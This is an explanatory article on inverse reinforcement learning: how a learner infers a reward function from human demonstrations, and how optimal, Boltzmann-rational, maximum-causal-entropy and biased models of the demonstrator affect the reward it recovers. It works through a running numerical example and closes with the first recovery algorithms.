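# Inverse reinforcement learning evaluated against suboptimal human demonstrators

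## The problem that inverse reinforcement learning solves

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what an agent is trying to achieve from its actions. The agent being observed, which may be a person or a simulated agent, is the demonstrator, and the algorithm that draws the inference is the learner. The learner outputs a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each action in each situation, with higher numbers for what the demonstrator wants more. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) treats IRL as a rough counterpart to revealed preference, the notion in economics and psychology that a shopper's purchases show what the shopper values.

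Inferring what people want from what they do requires an assumption about how they choose their actions. If a driver takes the motorway, a learner can infer that the driver prefers it only by assuming that the driver knew about the alternative route and chose sensibly between the two. People forget, misjudge and give in to temptation, so this assumption is never exactly true, and the recovered reward may be wrong as a result.

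### Decision problems, policies and value

Reinforcement learning is the study of algorithms that learn by trial and error to collect reward. It describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), and IRL uses the same description. An MDP has a set of states S and a set of actions A. Its transition function T gives the probability T(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and its reward function r gives the reward r(s, a) for taking that action in that state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. An MDP also has a starting state and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Some versions also fix a horizon, the number of steps after which the task ends.

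The discount factor γ determines how much delay reduces the value of a reward. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, so with γ = 0.9, each step of delay reduces its value by another 10%.

A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, and the value of the policy is the discounted reward that it earns on average:

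V(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

An optimal policy is one whose value no other policy exceeds. To compare single actions, researchers use the Q-function. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then continuing optimally. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best that can follow. An optimal policy chooses, in every state, an action with the highest Q.

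For example, a person chooses once between two options. The near option gives a reward of 1 now and ends the task. The far option gives nothing now and a reward of x two steps later. The true x is 3, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The Bellman equation gives the far option's value by working backwards from the end. The far reward is worth 3 when it is collected, 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 one step earlier, and 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.43 at the moment of choice. The near option is worth 1, so the optimal policy takes the far option.

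### From behaviour back to reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning computes a policy from a reward. Given x = 3, for example, the calculation above returns "take the far option". In IRL, the reward is unknown, and the learner has to infer x from the two options, the delay, the discount factor and the person's choice.

The reversal is useful because specifying the reward is often the hard part. Chess has a ready-made reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) contrast chess with cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, for which reinforcement learning offers no guidance on what the reward should be. Driving is harder still. In their encyclopedia entry *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2017) list some of the things a good driver trades off, such as speed, following distance, lane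 preference, how often to change lanes, and distance from the curb. Engineers can spend a lot of effort adjusting the weights on these factors until the optimal policy performs the task as they intended. A competent driver could not state the weights either, but their driving is evidence about them.

Control engineers had met this difficulty decades earlier. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman asked, for linear systems with quadratic costs, which costs make a given control law (the engineer's term for a policy) optimal. This became known as the inverse optimal control problem. The following year, *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems* (Obermayer and Muckler, 1965), a report for NASA, applied the idea to human operators steering machines. Obermayer and Muckler observed that designers were trying one performance index after another until they judged the result good. They proposed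 instead to assume that the operator was already optimising some index and to compute which one. Because any control system, even an unstable one, is optimal for some loss function, they considered only systems that met conditions such as stability. Their calculations, on published mathematical models of human operators, were inconclusive, though some trends fitted the hypothesis of an optimising operator.

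The problem entered machine learning when Russell (1998) posed it in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave three algorithms, two for a learner that knows the demonstrator's entire policy and one for the more realistic case of a learner that has only a finite set of trajectories. They assumed the behaviour was optimal and found, as the control engineers had, that a large set of reward functions makes any given policy optimal. Economists had been estimating people's preferences from sequences of choices since the 1980s, under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust survey both literatures and find that researchers in the two fields independently developed much the same mathematics.

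### Two uses, two standards of success

Skalse and Abate distinguish two reasons for wanting the reward, and the distinction decides what counts as a mistake.

One reason to infer a reward is to imitate a skill. A robot that learns to drive from a good driver needs a reward that produces good driving, which need not be the reward the driver has in mind. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave an algorithm that may never recover the expert's reward function but returns a policy that performs close to the expert's, as measured by that unknown reward. The algorithm assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed or distance from the curb. Two policies that accumulate the same expected discounted total of every feature then have the same value whatever the weights are, so the learner can match the expert without knowing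 the weights. The guarantee is relative to the expert, so a learner that matches a poor driver will also drive poorly.

The other reason is to learn what a person wants, usually so that a machine can help the person get it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes this task as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive reward according to the human's reward function, which the robot does not know at the start. For this purpose, the learned reward function has to be correct, because a robot assistant has different abilities from the person and will meet situations that the person never demonstrated. A reward function that merely reproduces the demonstrated behaviour can go wrong when the robot does something new.

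Both motives can apply to the same working system. According to Rawat and Rust, the largest published application of IRL is a 360-million-parameter model of travellers' route preferences, built from Google Maps data on 110 million trips. It captures trade-offs between traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and route recommendations based on it improved global route quality by 16 to 24%.

### Why not copy the policy?

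Behaviour cloning is a simpler method of imitation than IRL. It fits a policy directly to the demonstrator's recorded states and actions, as in any other prediction problem. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents it as an alternative to IRL. Cloning requires no assumptions about what the demonstrator wants or how well the demonstrator plans, so IRL's extra assumptions need to be justified.

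Learning a reward helps mainly when the environment changes. A cloned policy is suited to the conditions in which the demonstrator acted, whereas a reward can be used to plan new behaviour in different conditions. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment with a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant". After training with an imitation method whose learned signal depended on the original conditions, the ant failed completely when the experimenters disabled two of its legs. With a reward learned by a method designed for transfer, it developed a new crawling gait. Their economic example also involves predicting behaviour under new conditions. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied so little that past behaviour alone could not show what a lower tax would do. Economists inferred car buyers' preferences from their behaviour under the existing tax, then computed how buyers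 with those preferences would behave under other rates. They calculated that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and cut emissions.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that demonstrations from a single MDP determine only part of the reward, so the learned reward transfers only to environments where that part is enough for planning. Demonstrations in as few as two sufficiently different environments can remove the ambiguity. Choosing the environments carefully can also reduce the number of demonstrations needed. Their method learned an equally transferable reward from up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with. These results assume that the demonstrator behaves as the learner's model predicts. When the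 demonstrator falls short of the model, there is an additional error proportional to the shortfall.

The second advantage of recovering a reward is that the learner may outperform the demonstrator. Suppose a driver means to leave the motorway at a certain exit but misses it one time in ten. A faithful clone also misses it one time in ten. A learner that has recovered the driver's actual reward, and plans well on it, takes the exit every time. This requires the learner to treat the missed exits as mistakes. If it infers instead that the driver prefers the longer route, planning on the recovered reward can give worse results than cloning.

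### The planner and the behavioural model

The planner is the procedure the demonstrator actually uses to turn a reward into behaviour, including any forgetfulness, haste or false beliefs. The behavioural model, which is easily confused with the planner, is the learner's assumption about that procedure.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, write the planner as a function D. It takes a world model w, meaning the MDP without its reward, together with a reward r, and returns a policy:

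π = D(w, r)

The learner sees π and knows w, but it has no direct access to D. It works with a behavioural model f in place of D and searches for a reward r̂ that satisfies

f(w, r̂) = π.

Skalse and Abate use an equation of this form to describe the reward a learner would infer from unlimited data. If f and D are the same function, r̂ is one of the rewards that would have led this demonstrator to act this way. If they differ, the model is misspecified, but the equation may still have a solution. The learner then explains the behaviour perfectly with a reward that the demonstrator does not have, and more data of the same kind will not reveal the error.

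Shah and colleagues give the example of a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects the work to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. The student wanted to finish on time but fell into what psychologists call the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own tasks will take.

The learner's conclusions depend on its model of the student. If it assumes that the student forecast correctly and chose optimally, it has to conclude that the student preferred the late nights and the missed deadline to the alternatives. Allowing for random error is of limited help, because random error has no direction. The learner still cannot tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. A learner that assumes the wrong bias, such as overweighting immediate pleasures,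 may infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. An assistant acting on that reward might delete the draft so that the student could write it again. To infer that the student wanted to finish on time, the learner needs a model that includes the underestimate.

The behaviour is identical in all of these cases. What varies is f, and with it the reward.

Nobody has a correct f for humans. Skalse and Abate think it will never be realistic to expect a model of human behaviour with no misspecification, except possibly in narrow domains, and they point to measurable differences between human data and data generated from the standard models. In the choice between near and far rewards, the planner is the process that leads the person from wanting the 3 to choosing an option. The learner observes only the choice and assumes a simple model of the planner, most often optimality or Boltzmann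 rationality, under which better actions are more probable but not certain.

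## How the human demonstrator is modelled

In the standard behavioural models, the demonstrator makes either no mistakes or random ones. Psychologists have also documented many systematic errors, such as impatience, which researchers model by changing one part of an optimal planner's calculation.

### Optimality

An optimal demonstrator takes only actions whose Q-value no other action exceeds:

π(a | s) > 0 only if Q(s, a) = max Q(s, b),

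where the maximum runs over all actions b available in state s. If several actions tie for the highest value, the demonstrator may pick among them in any way.

In the choice between the near and far rewards, the learner does not know the far reward x. At the moment of choice the far option is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × x = 0.81x and the near option is worth 1. An optimal person who takes the far option therefore reveals that x is at least 1/0.81, or about 1.23.

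Because the model assumes the person is optimal, a single mistake can make the learner infer the wrong x. Suppose the true x is 3 and the person makes the choice a hundred times, taking the far option 99 times and the near option once, out of haste. An optimal person would take both only if the two options were worth exactly the same, so the learner must infer that x is 1.23. The 99 good choices can't correct this estimate because the model gives every mistake a probability of zero.

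### Boltzmann rationality

Boltzmann rationality removes this problem by giving every action some probability, and better actions more of it:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b))

The sum runs over the available actions b, and exp(z) is e ≈ 2.718 raised to the power z. The parameter β, the inverse temperature, sets how strongly an action's value affects the person's choice. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and when β is large the person almost always picks a best action. The names come from statistical physics, where the same formula gives the probability of each state of a system at a given temperature.

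In the running example, the far option is worth 2.43 and the near option 1. With β = 1, the person takes the far option with probability exp(2.43) / (exp(2.43) + exp(1)), which is 81%. This probability is 54% with β = 0.1 and 99% with β = 3. The odds in favour of the far option are exp(β × 1.43), where 1.43 is the difference in value, so the more value a mistake loses, the rarer it is. A person with β = 3 takes the near option about once in 74 choices, so seeing them take it once in a hundred choices no longer rules out x = 3.

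The exponential form goes back to a condition that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959, the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It requires the relative odds of two options to stay the same whatever else is on offer. If a diner picks soup twice as often as salad, adding a pie to the menu should leave that ratio at two to one. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, shows how the formula follows. Assume that the odds of a over b depend only on the difference between their values, through some function ψ. With three actions, the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c must equal the odds of a over c, which means that

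ψ(d₁) ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂).

If better actions are always more probable, the only functions that satisfy this equation are exponentials, ψ(d) = exp(βd) with β > 0. This result holds only with at least three actions. With two, as in the choice between near and far, any increasing function of the difference would satisfy Luce's condition, so the exponential is a convention.

The Boltzmann formula also exactly describes a person who sees each action's value with an independent random error and takes the action that looks best, provided the errors follow the skewed Gumbel distribution. Yellott proved in 1977 that, with three or more options, no other error distribution makes such a person's choices satisfy Luce's condition.

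Luce's condition fails when options resemble one another. Philosophers and economists illustrate this with a red bus and a blue bus that run the same route. Painting half the buses blue should not make car drivers more likely to take the bus, but under the formula it does. In the running example, adding a second copy of the near option lowers the probability of the far one from 81% to 68%, although the copy gives the person nothing new to choose. Pitis describes a remedy from economics, the nested logit model, which groups similar actions and then applies the formula between groups and within them.

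### How it became the default

Cognitive scientists used the formula to explain how people understand one another. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe) described an observer who assumes that others tend to act rationally and infers their goals from their actions. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) tested this account. In one experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through a simple maze and, at set points, rated how likely it was to be heading for each of three marked goals. The best of the models compared inverted a Boltzmann-rational planner and allowed the goal to change along the way. With β = 2, it closely matched the average ratings.

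This evidence suggests that people interpret others as roughly rational with some noise, but it doesn't show whether the people they watch act that way.

In machine learning, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, describe a quick move away from optimal demonstrators. Several groups, working at about the same time and for different reasons, settled on models in which an action's probability rises exponentially with its value. The formula then proved useful for other kinds of evidence. A person who says which of two robot trajectories is better, or who presses a stop button partway through one, is also choosing from a set of options. For a comparison, the probability of preferring trajectory A to trajectory B is

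exp(β r(A)) / (exp(β r(A)) + exp(β r(B))),

where r(A) is the total reward along A. The same formula underlies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train language models on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Because one formula covers all these cases, a learner can combine demonstrations, comparisons and interventions in a single calculation.

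*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most current Bayesian methods, which compute a probability for every candidate reward function, require the designer to supply β. Ghosal and colleagues observe that leaving β out of the formula, as many papers do, amounts to setting it to 1.

How much this matters depends on whether anything fixes the scale of the rewards. Pitis points out that choices identify only the product of β and the reward scale, since doubling every reward and halving β leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. If the whole reward function is unknown, setting β to 1 only sets the units. In the running example, however, the learner knows that the near reward is 1, which fixes the scale. If it sees a person take the far option 81% of the time, it correctly infers that x is 3 with β = 1, but infers 2.1 with β = 2 and 4.8 with β = 0.5.

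### Maximum causal entropy

Maximum causal entropy, a model that Brian Ziebart and colleagues developed, reaches a similar kind of randomness by another route. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions in a state:

H(π(· | s)) = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s)

It is 0 when the person always takes the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. The demonstrator in this model maximises reward plus a bonus for entropy,

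E[ Σ γ^t ( r(s_t, a_t) + α H(π(· | s_t)) ) ],

where the sum runs over time steps t. The weight α plays the part of 1/β, so a large bonus means a noisy demonstrator.

The entropy bonus comes from the need to choose among the many policies that accumulate the same average totals of features such as speed or distance from the curb. Ziebart's rule is to pick the policy with the most entropy, because any other would add a pattern that the totals do not support. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), which applies the rule to large populations of interacting agents, calls the result the least biased explanation of the data.

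"Causal" means that each action may depend on earlier events but not on later ones. Ziebart's earlier method, maximum entropy IRL, violated this restriction when the environment was random. A car's path on an icy road varies with both the driver's choices and the car's skidding, and the earlier method counted both kinds of variation as entropy. According to the survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), the method could therefore produce policies that head for the most unpredictable parts of the environment. Causal entropy counts only the variation that comes from the person's choices.

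A learner can compute this demonstrator's policy with a small change to the Bellman equation, which gives the "soft" Bellman equations:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q(s, a))

π(a | s) = exp(β (Q(s, a) − V(s)))

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the soft Bellman equations replace the maximum over actions in the standard Bellman equations with a smooth function, log-sum-exp. The soft value of a state is at least the value of its best action and, with n actions available, exceeds it by at most (log n)/β.

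Pitis interprets the entropy bonus as an option premium, the extra value of choosing for oneself over having an outcome imposed. Read literally, the model describes a person who values having options, but its popularity does not depend on that reading. By the 1980s, economists working on dynamic discrete choice had derived the same soft equations from Gumbel-distributed shocks to the value of each action, without assuming that people value having options.

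### Three planners under one name

Papers use "Boltzmann rational" for planners that behave differently. These planners all turn values into probabilities with the exponential formula, but what the person expects to happen after the current choice varies from planner to planner.

Shah and colleagues, like Skalse and Abate, apply the formula to the optimal Q-values. Their demonstrator plans as though every later choice will be perfect, but then makes random errors in those choices.

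Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, put the noise inside the planning. They replace the maximum in the Bellman equation with the Boltzmann operator, which is the average of the actions' values weighted by the probability of taking each one:

Boltz(q) = Σ qᵢ exp(β qᵢ) / Σ exp(β qᵢ)

This demonstrator expects to make mistakes later and allows for them now.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan use the soft Q-values of maximum causal entropy in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022). They describe the maximum entropy model as equivalent to Boltzmann rationality, but Skalse and Abate list the two as separate models.

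The running example does not separate these planners, because the person chooses only once. Adding a second decision does. Suppose that, halfway to the far reward, the person can give up and get nothing. At that point continuing is worth 2.7 and giving up is worth 0. With β = 1:

- Under noise on optimal Q-values, the person expects to continue, values the halfway point at 2.7, and starts towards the far reward 81% of the time.
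- Under the Boltzmann operator, the person expects to give up 6% of the time. The halfway point is worth only 2.53, and the person starts out 78% of the time.
- Under soft Q-values, the extra option raises the halfway point to 2.77, and the person starts out 82% of the time.

The gaps widen when the extra option is a good one. If the person cannot give up but can finish the journey by either of two identical paths, the demonstrators with noise on optimal Q-values and with the Boltzmann operator still set out 81% of the time, while the soft demonstrator sets out 89% of the time because two equally good paths add a large entropy bonus. A learner that assumed noise on optimal Q-values would infer from the 89% that x is 3.8, when it is 3.

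All three planners approach optimality as β grows, so the differences matter most for very noisy demonstrators in long tasks.

### What random error cannot express

A noisy demonstrator can occasionally take any action, but for any β above 0, a better action is more probable than a worse one in every state. The model therefore cannot represent a person who reliably errs in one direction.

A myopic person gives too little weight to the future. Suppose this person wants the far reward as much as before, with x = 3, but discounts at 0.5 per step instead of 0.9. The far option is now worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.75, which is less than the near option's value of 1, so the person takes the near option. If the person is also noisy, with β = 1, they take the near option 56% of the time.

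No value of β reproduces this behaviour with x = 3 and a discount factor of 0.9, because the predicted probability of choosing the far option would then be at least half. A learner that assumes β = 1 and no myopia has to change the reward to fit the choices, and it infers that x is 0.93. This estimate fits perfectly, but it implies that the person values the far reward slightly less than the near one, when they actually value it three times as much. Adjusting β would not correct the error, because any positive β implies that x is below 1.23.

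Other departures from the model produce similar errors. Baker and colleagues give the example of a woman walking down the street who stops and runs back the way she came. An observer who assumes a single fixed destination can explain her path only by a low β, which fits most paths moderately well but none closely. She may have changed her mind or finished an errand, but an observer can infer that only if the model allows goals to change or come in stages.

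Boltzmann rationality also does not describe a demonstrator who is still learning the task. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) stresses that Boltzmann rationality models an inability to optimise, not learning or exploration. The paper instead models the person as acting on an estimate of the reward that approaches the true reward over time. The total error may grow without limit, but more slowly than the number of steps, so the average error per step shrinks to zero.

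Some researchers keep the formula and let β vary. In a standard baseline that *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) analyses, all demonstrators share one reward function but each has a separate β to reflect skill. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues that a fixed β treats every departure from the reward as uniform noise, and proposes changing β so that less reliable judgements count for less. Both changes adjust how much weight the learner gives the evidence, but they don't show the direction of the person's errors.

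### Biases as changes to the Bellman update

Chan and colleagues devised a systematic way to write down errors that have a direction. They start from value iteration, a standard method of computing an optimal policy. It begins with a guess at the value V(s) of each state and repeatedly applies the Bellman update,

V(s) ← max Σ T(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ],

until the values settle. The maximum runs over actions and the sum over next states, and the reward may depend on the state that the person reaches. Each bias changes one part of this update and has a parameter that sets its strength.

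The biased planners of Chan and colleagues, except the Boltzmann one, keep the maximum in the Bellman equation, so their mistakes are consistent. Other researchers combine bias with noise. Shah and colleagues test each biased demonstrator with and without Boltzmann noise, and Hong and colleagues put false discount factors and transition probabilities into the soft Bellman equations. Two papers on "myopia" may therefore study demonstrators who behave rather differently.

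#### Impatience

The simplest way to model myopia is to lower the discount factor γ. As γ approaches 0, the person considers only the immediate reward. In the running example, the person switches to the near option once γ falls below about 0.58.

A short planning horizon is a more abrupt kind of myopia. The person performs only h Bellman updates, and so ignores any reward beyond the first h steps, counting the present one. Shah and colleagues use this to represent limited computation, since a person who cannot think far ahead may never notice a distant reward. With h = 2, the person in the running example values the far option at 0 and takes the near one however large x is, so their choices carry no information about x. A person with a discount factor of 0.5 would switch to the far option once x exceeded 4.

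Neither kind of myopia accounts for changes of mind. Shah and colleagues give the example of a choice between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days. Most people choose the $110, but after 30 days some of them prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow. A person with a constant discount factor would never switch, because the second payment comes one day after the first on both occasions.

Under hyperbolic discounting, a demonstrator's preference between two rewards can reverse as the rewards get closer. A reward t steps away is multiplied by 1/(1 + kt), where k sets the degree of impatience. With k = 1 and steps of one day, $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44 and $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23, so the demonstrator prefers the $110. Once the first payment is due, the $100 is worth 100 and the $110 only 55, so the demonstrator prefers the $100. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents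 With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites extensive behavioural research in which hyperbolic discounting describes people better than exponential discounting does, and a proof that only exponential discounting never leads to such reversals.

Because a hyperbolic discounter's preferences change, the discount curve alone does not determine what the person will do. Skalse and Abate show this with the choice to join a gym. Membership costs 1, exercising costs 16 one step later, and the benefits, worth 30, come one step after that. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the outset, so it looks worthwhile. After the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home, worth 0, looks better. Three kinds of planner handle the conflict differently:

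- A resolute planner keeps to the original plan, joins and exercises.
- A naive planner expects to exercise, joins, and then goes home.
- A sophisticated planner foresees going home and does not join.

A learner that assumes optimality would infer the wrong reward from the naive person's behaviour. The person paid for a membership and then went home, although they could have gone home without paying. If that behaviour were optimal, the person would have to find paying itself rewarding, so the learner would infer a reward for paying.

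Shah and colleagues show the same contrast in a grid where a small reward lies on the way to a large one, and neither person's policy resembles random error. The naive person sets off for the large reward but stops at the small one. The sophisticated person expects to give in, so takes a longer and more dangerous route that avoids the small reward.

Chan and colleagues write hyperbolic discounting as a change to the update:

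V(s) ← max Σ T(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + V(s′) ] / [ 1 + k V(s′) ]

Despite the shared name, this is a different model. A single reward x that is t steps away has a value of x/(1 + ktx), so large rewards lose value faster than small ones. With k = 1, the far reward of 3 is worth 0.43 under this update and 1 under the ordinary hyperbolic curve. The update also produces a single policy, so it does not distinguish between naive and sophisticated planners.

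#### False beliefs about chance

Optimal planning relies on the true transition probabilities, and people often misjudge them. The illusion of control is the tendency to overestimate one's power over random events. Chan and colleagues represent it by raising each probability to a power n and rescaling so that the results add up to 1:

Tₙ(s′ | s, a) = T(s′ | s, a)ⁿ / Σ T(s″ | s, a)ⁿ

With n = 2, a person who has an 80% chance of moving as intended believes the chance is 94%. As n grows, the world comes to seem deterministic to the person, and as n approaches 0, all possible outcomes seem equally likely. Shah and colleagues use the same idea for their overconfident and underconfident demonstrators. The overconfident demonstrator overestimates the probability of the most likely outcome and walks close to a penalty to save time, while the underconfident one takes a long detour around it.

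Optimism and pessimism depend on how much the person likes each outcome. Chan and colleagues multiply each probability by an exponential in the outcome's value and again rescale:

T_ω(s′ | s, a) ∝ T(s′ | s, a) exp(ω [ r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ])

A positive ω makes good outcomes seem more likely to the demonstrator than they are, a negative ω does the same for bad outcomes, and ω = 0 leaves the probabilities unchanged. The student from the previous section who expected to finish a paper in two weeks can be modelled with a positive ω.

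Optimism and the illusion of control can push in opposite directions. Suppose the far option pays off only 40% of the time, and the person learns whether it will immediately after choosing. It is then worth 0.4 × 2.43 = 0.97, and an unbiased person narrowly prefers the near option. An optimist with ω = 1 believes the chance of success is 88%, values the far option at 2.15 and takes it. A person with the illusion of control, at n = 2, believes the chance is only 31%, because the formula for this bias exaggerates the probability of the most likely outcome, which here is failure. The formula produces an illusion of control only when the intended result is also the most likely one, as it usually is in the grids on which researchers test it.

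Unlike the illusion of control, optimism makes a person's beliefs depend on the reward. This also makes the learner's task harder, because a different reward changes both what the person wants and what they expect.

#### Distorted rewards

People also perceive the rewards themselves unevenly. Chan and colleagues model this with a function inspired by prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses. Before planning, the person replaces each reward r with

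log(1 + r) if r is positive, and −c log(1 + |r|) if r is negative.

The logarithm makes each additional unit count for less, and c sets how much more heavily losses weigh than gains. A person with c = 2 turns down a 50-50 bet to win 2 or lose 1, although the bet is worth 0.5 on average. The running example has no losses. The near reward feels like 0.69 and the far one, after discounting, like 1.12, so the person still prefers the far option but by a smaller margin. The formula leaves out another part of prospect theory, the distorted weighting of probabilities.

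Chan and colleagues note that a demonstrator who exaggerates losses behaves exactly like an optimal planner with a different reward function. A learner therefore cannot infer from behaviour alone whether the demonstrator exaggerates losses or really suffers that much from them.

Another bias in their catalogue concerns how people add up an experience. Studies of duration neglect find that people sometimes judge an experience by its most intense moment and ignore how long it lasted. The "extremal" update keeps the larger of two quantities at each step:

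V(s) ← max Σ T(s′ | s, a) max[ r(s, a, s′), (1 − α) r(s, a, s′) + α V(s′) ]

Here α is a number between 0 and 1, unrelated to the entropy weight. At α = 1 the person cares only about the highest single reward along the way and would choose one reward of 3 over ten rewards of 2. At α = 0 the person takes the highest immediate reward.

For intermediate values of α, the learner cannot use the running example to distinguish an impatient person from one who cares mainly about peak rewards, however often it observes the choice. The steps before the far reward give no reward, so each one multiplies the far reward's value by α. With α = 0.5, the far option is worth 0.75, the same as it is to the myopic person with a discount factor of 0.5. To tell the two apart, the learner would need a task with several rewards along one path.

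#### The biases compared

The table applies these biases to the original choice, in which the far reward of 3 is certain. The last column adds Boltzmann noise with β = 1 to the biased values.

| Demonstrator | Near option | Far option | Choice without noise | Takes the far option with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased, discount factor 0.9 | 1 | 2.43 | far | 81% |
| Myopic, discount factor 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | near | 44% |
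| Short horizon, h = 2 | 1 | 0 | near | 27% |
| Hyperbolic curve, k = 2 | 1 | 0.6 | near | 40% |
| Prospect-style rewards | 0.69 | 1.12 | far | 61% |
| Peak only, α = 1 | 1 | 3 | far | 88% |

All six people want the same things, but a learner that modelled each of them as the unbiased person in the top row would infer six different values of x, from 0 for the short-horizon person to 3.7 for the one who cares only about the peak.

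Chan and colleagues chose their formulas to cover every part of the update, and they acknowledge that people have a mixture of biases, including some nobody has yet identified. Each formula also applies one distortion uniformly across a task, whereas people's mistakes often concern particular facts, such as whether a shop is open or how a vehicle responds to its controls. Some researchers model these specific false beliefs directly. Others don't specify the bias in advance. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022), for example, starts from a probability distribution over whole policies and updates it as the person acts, so its predictions come to include mistakes the person keeps making.

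## How a reward function is recovered from behaviour

An IRL algorithm takes as input an MDP without the reward, and the demonstrator's policy or recorded trajectories. It combines a model of the demonstrator's behaviour with a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit that behaviour. Early algorithms assume that the demonstrator is optimal or only try to match the demonstrator's performance. Most later ones assume that the demonstrator makes random errors, and they fit the reward by statistical methods.

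### Linear constraints and a margin

The first algorithm in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* takes the demonstrator's entire policy and assumes that it is optimal. The reward depends only on the state, so the learner can write it as a vector r with one entry per state. Let P* be the matrix of transition probabilities under the demonstrator's actions, with one row per state, and let Pₐ be the matrix for some other action a. The value of following the demonstrator satisfies v = r + γP*v, and solving for v gives

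v = (I − γP*)⁻¹ r,

where I is the identity matrix. The demonstrator's actions are optimal if, in every state, they lead to next states at least as valuable as any other action would. This means P*v ≥ Pₐv for every a, or, after substituting for v,

(P* − Pₐ)(I − γP*)⁻¹ r ≥ 0.

These inequalities are linear in r. A grid with 256 cells and five actions gives 1,024 of them.

Many rewards satisfy the inequalities, including a reward of zero everywhere, so the algorithm also needs a rule for choosing one. It looks for a reward under which the demonstrator's action beats the next best action by as much as possible, and which is zero in most states. It therefore maximises

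Σ (value of the demonstrator's action − value of the next best action) − λ Σ |r(s)|,

where both sums run over states and no reward may exceed a fixed size. The penalty weight λ controls how sparse the reward is. The result is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly.

Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, tested a modern implementation on a 16 × 16 grid. Given the complete policy of an optimal demonstrator, the program took 1.65 seconds to recover an approximation of the reward. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, where 1 means the two are proportional and a random reward scores about 0. The optimal policy for the recovered reward matched the demonstrator's in 94% of the cells.

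In the running example, the far option is worth 0.81x and the near option is worth 1. If the person always takes the near option, x is at most 1.23. The margin is 1 − 0.81x, which grows as x falls. With λ above 0.81, the program returns x = 0, and with λ below 0.81, it returns the most negative x that the size limit allows. The behaviour therefore sets only an upper limit on x, and the designer's choice of λ determines which value below that limit the program returns.

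The program assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally. If the demonstrator makes the same mistake every time, the learner treats it as a preference. If the demonstrator acts differently on different visits to a state, the constraints may conflict. Zhu and colleagues note that strongly inconsistent behaviour can leave the program with no solution, or with only the useless answer of zero reward everywhere. They propose splitting the trajectory into segments and fitting a separate reward to each, and demonstrate this on a simulated snake in a grid where the reward moves each time the snake collects it. Splitting the trajectory helps when a demonstrator's goals change, but it still assumes optimal behaviour within each segment. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, Ng and Russell named suboptimal actions as an important problem for later research.

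### Matching the demonstrator's features

Abbeel and Ng drop the requirement that the demonstrator be optimal. They write the reward as r(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of state s and w their weights. A policy's feature counts are the discounted totals of the features that it accumulates on average:

F(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γ φ(s₁) + γ² φ(s₂) + … ]

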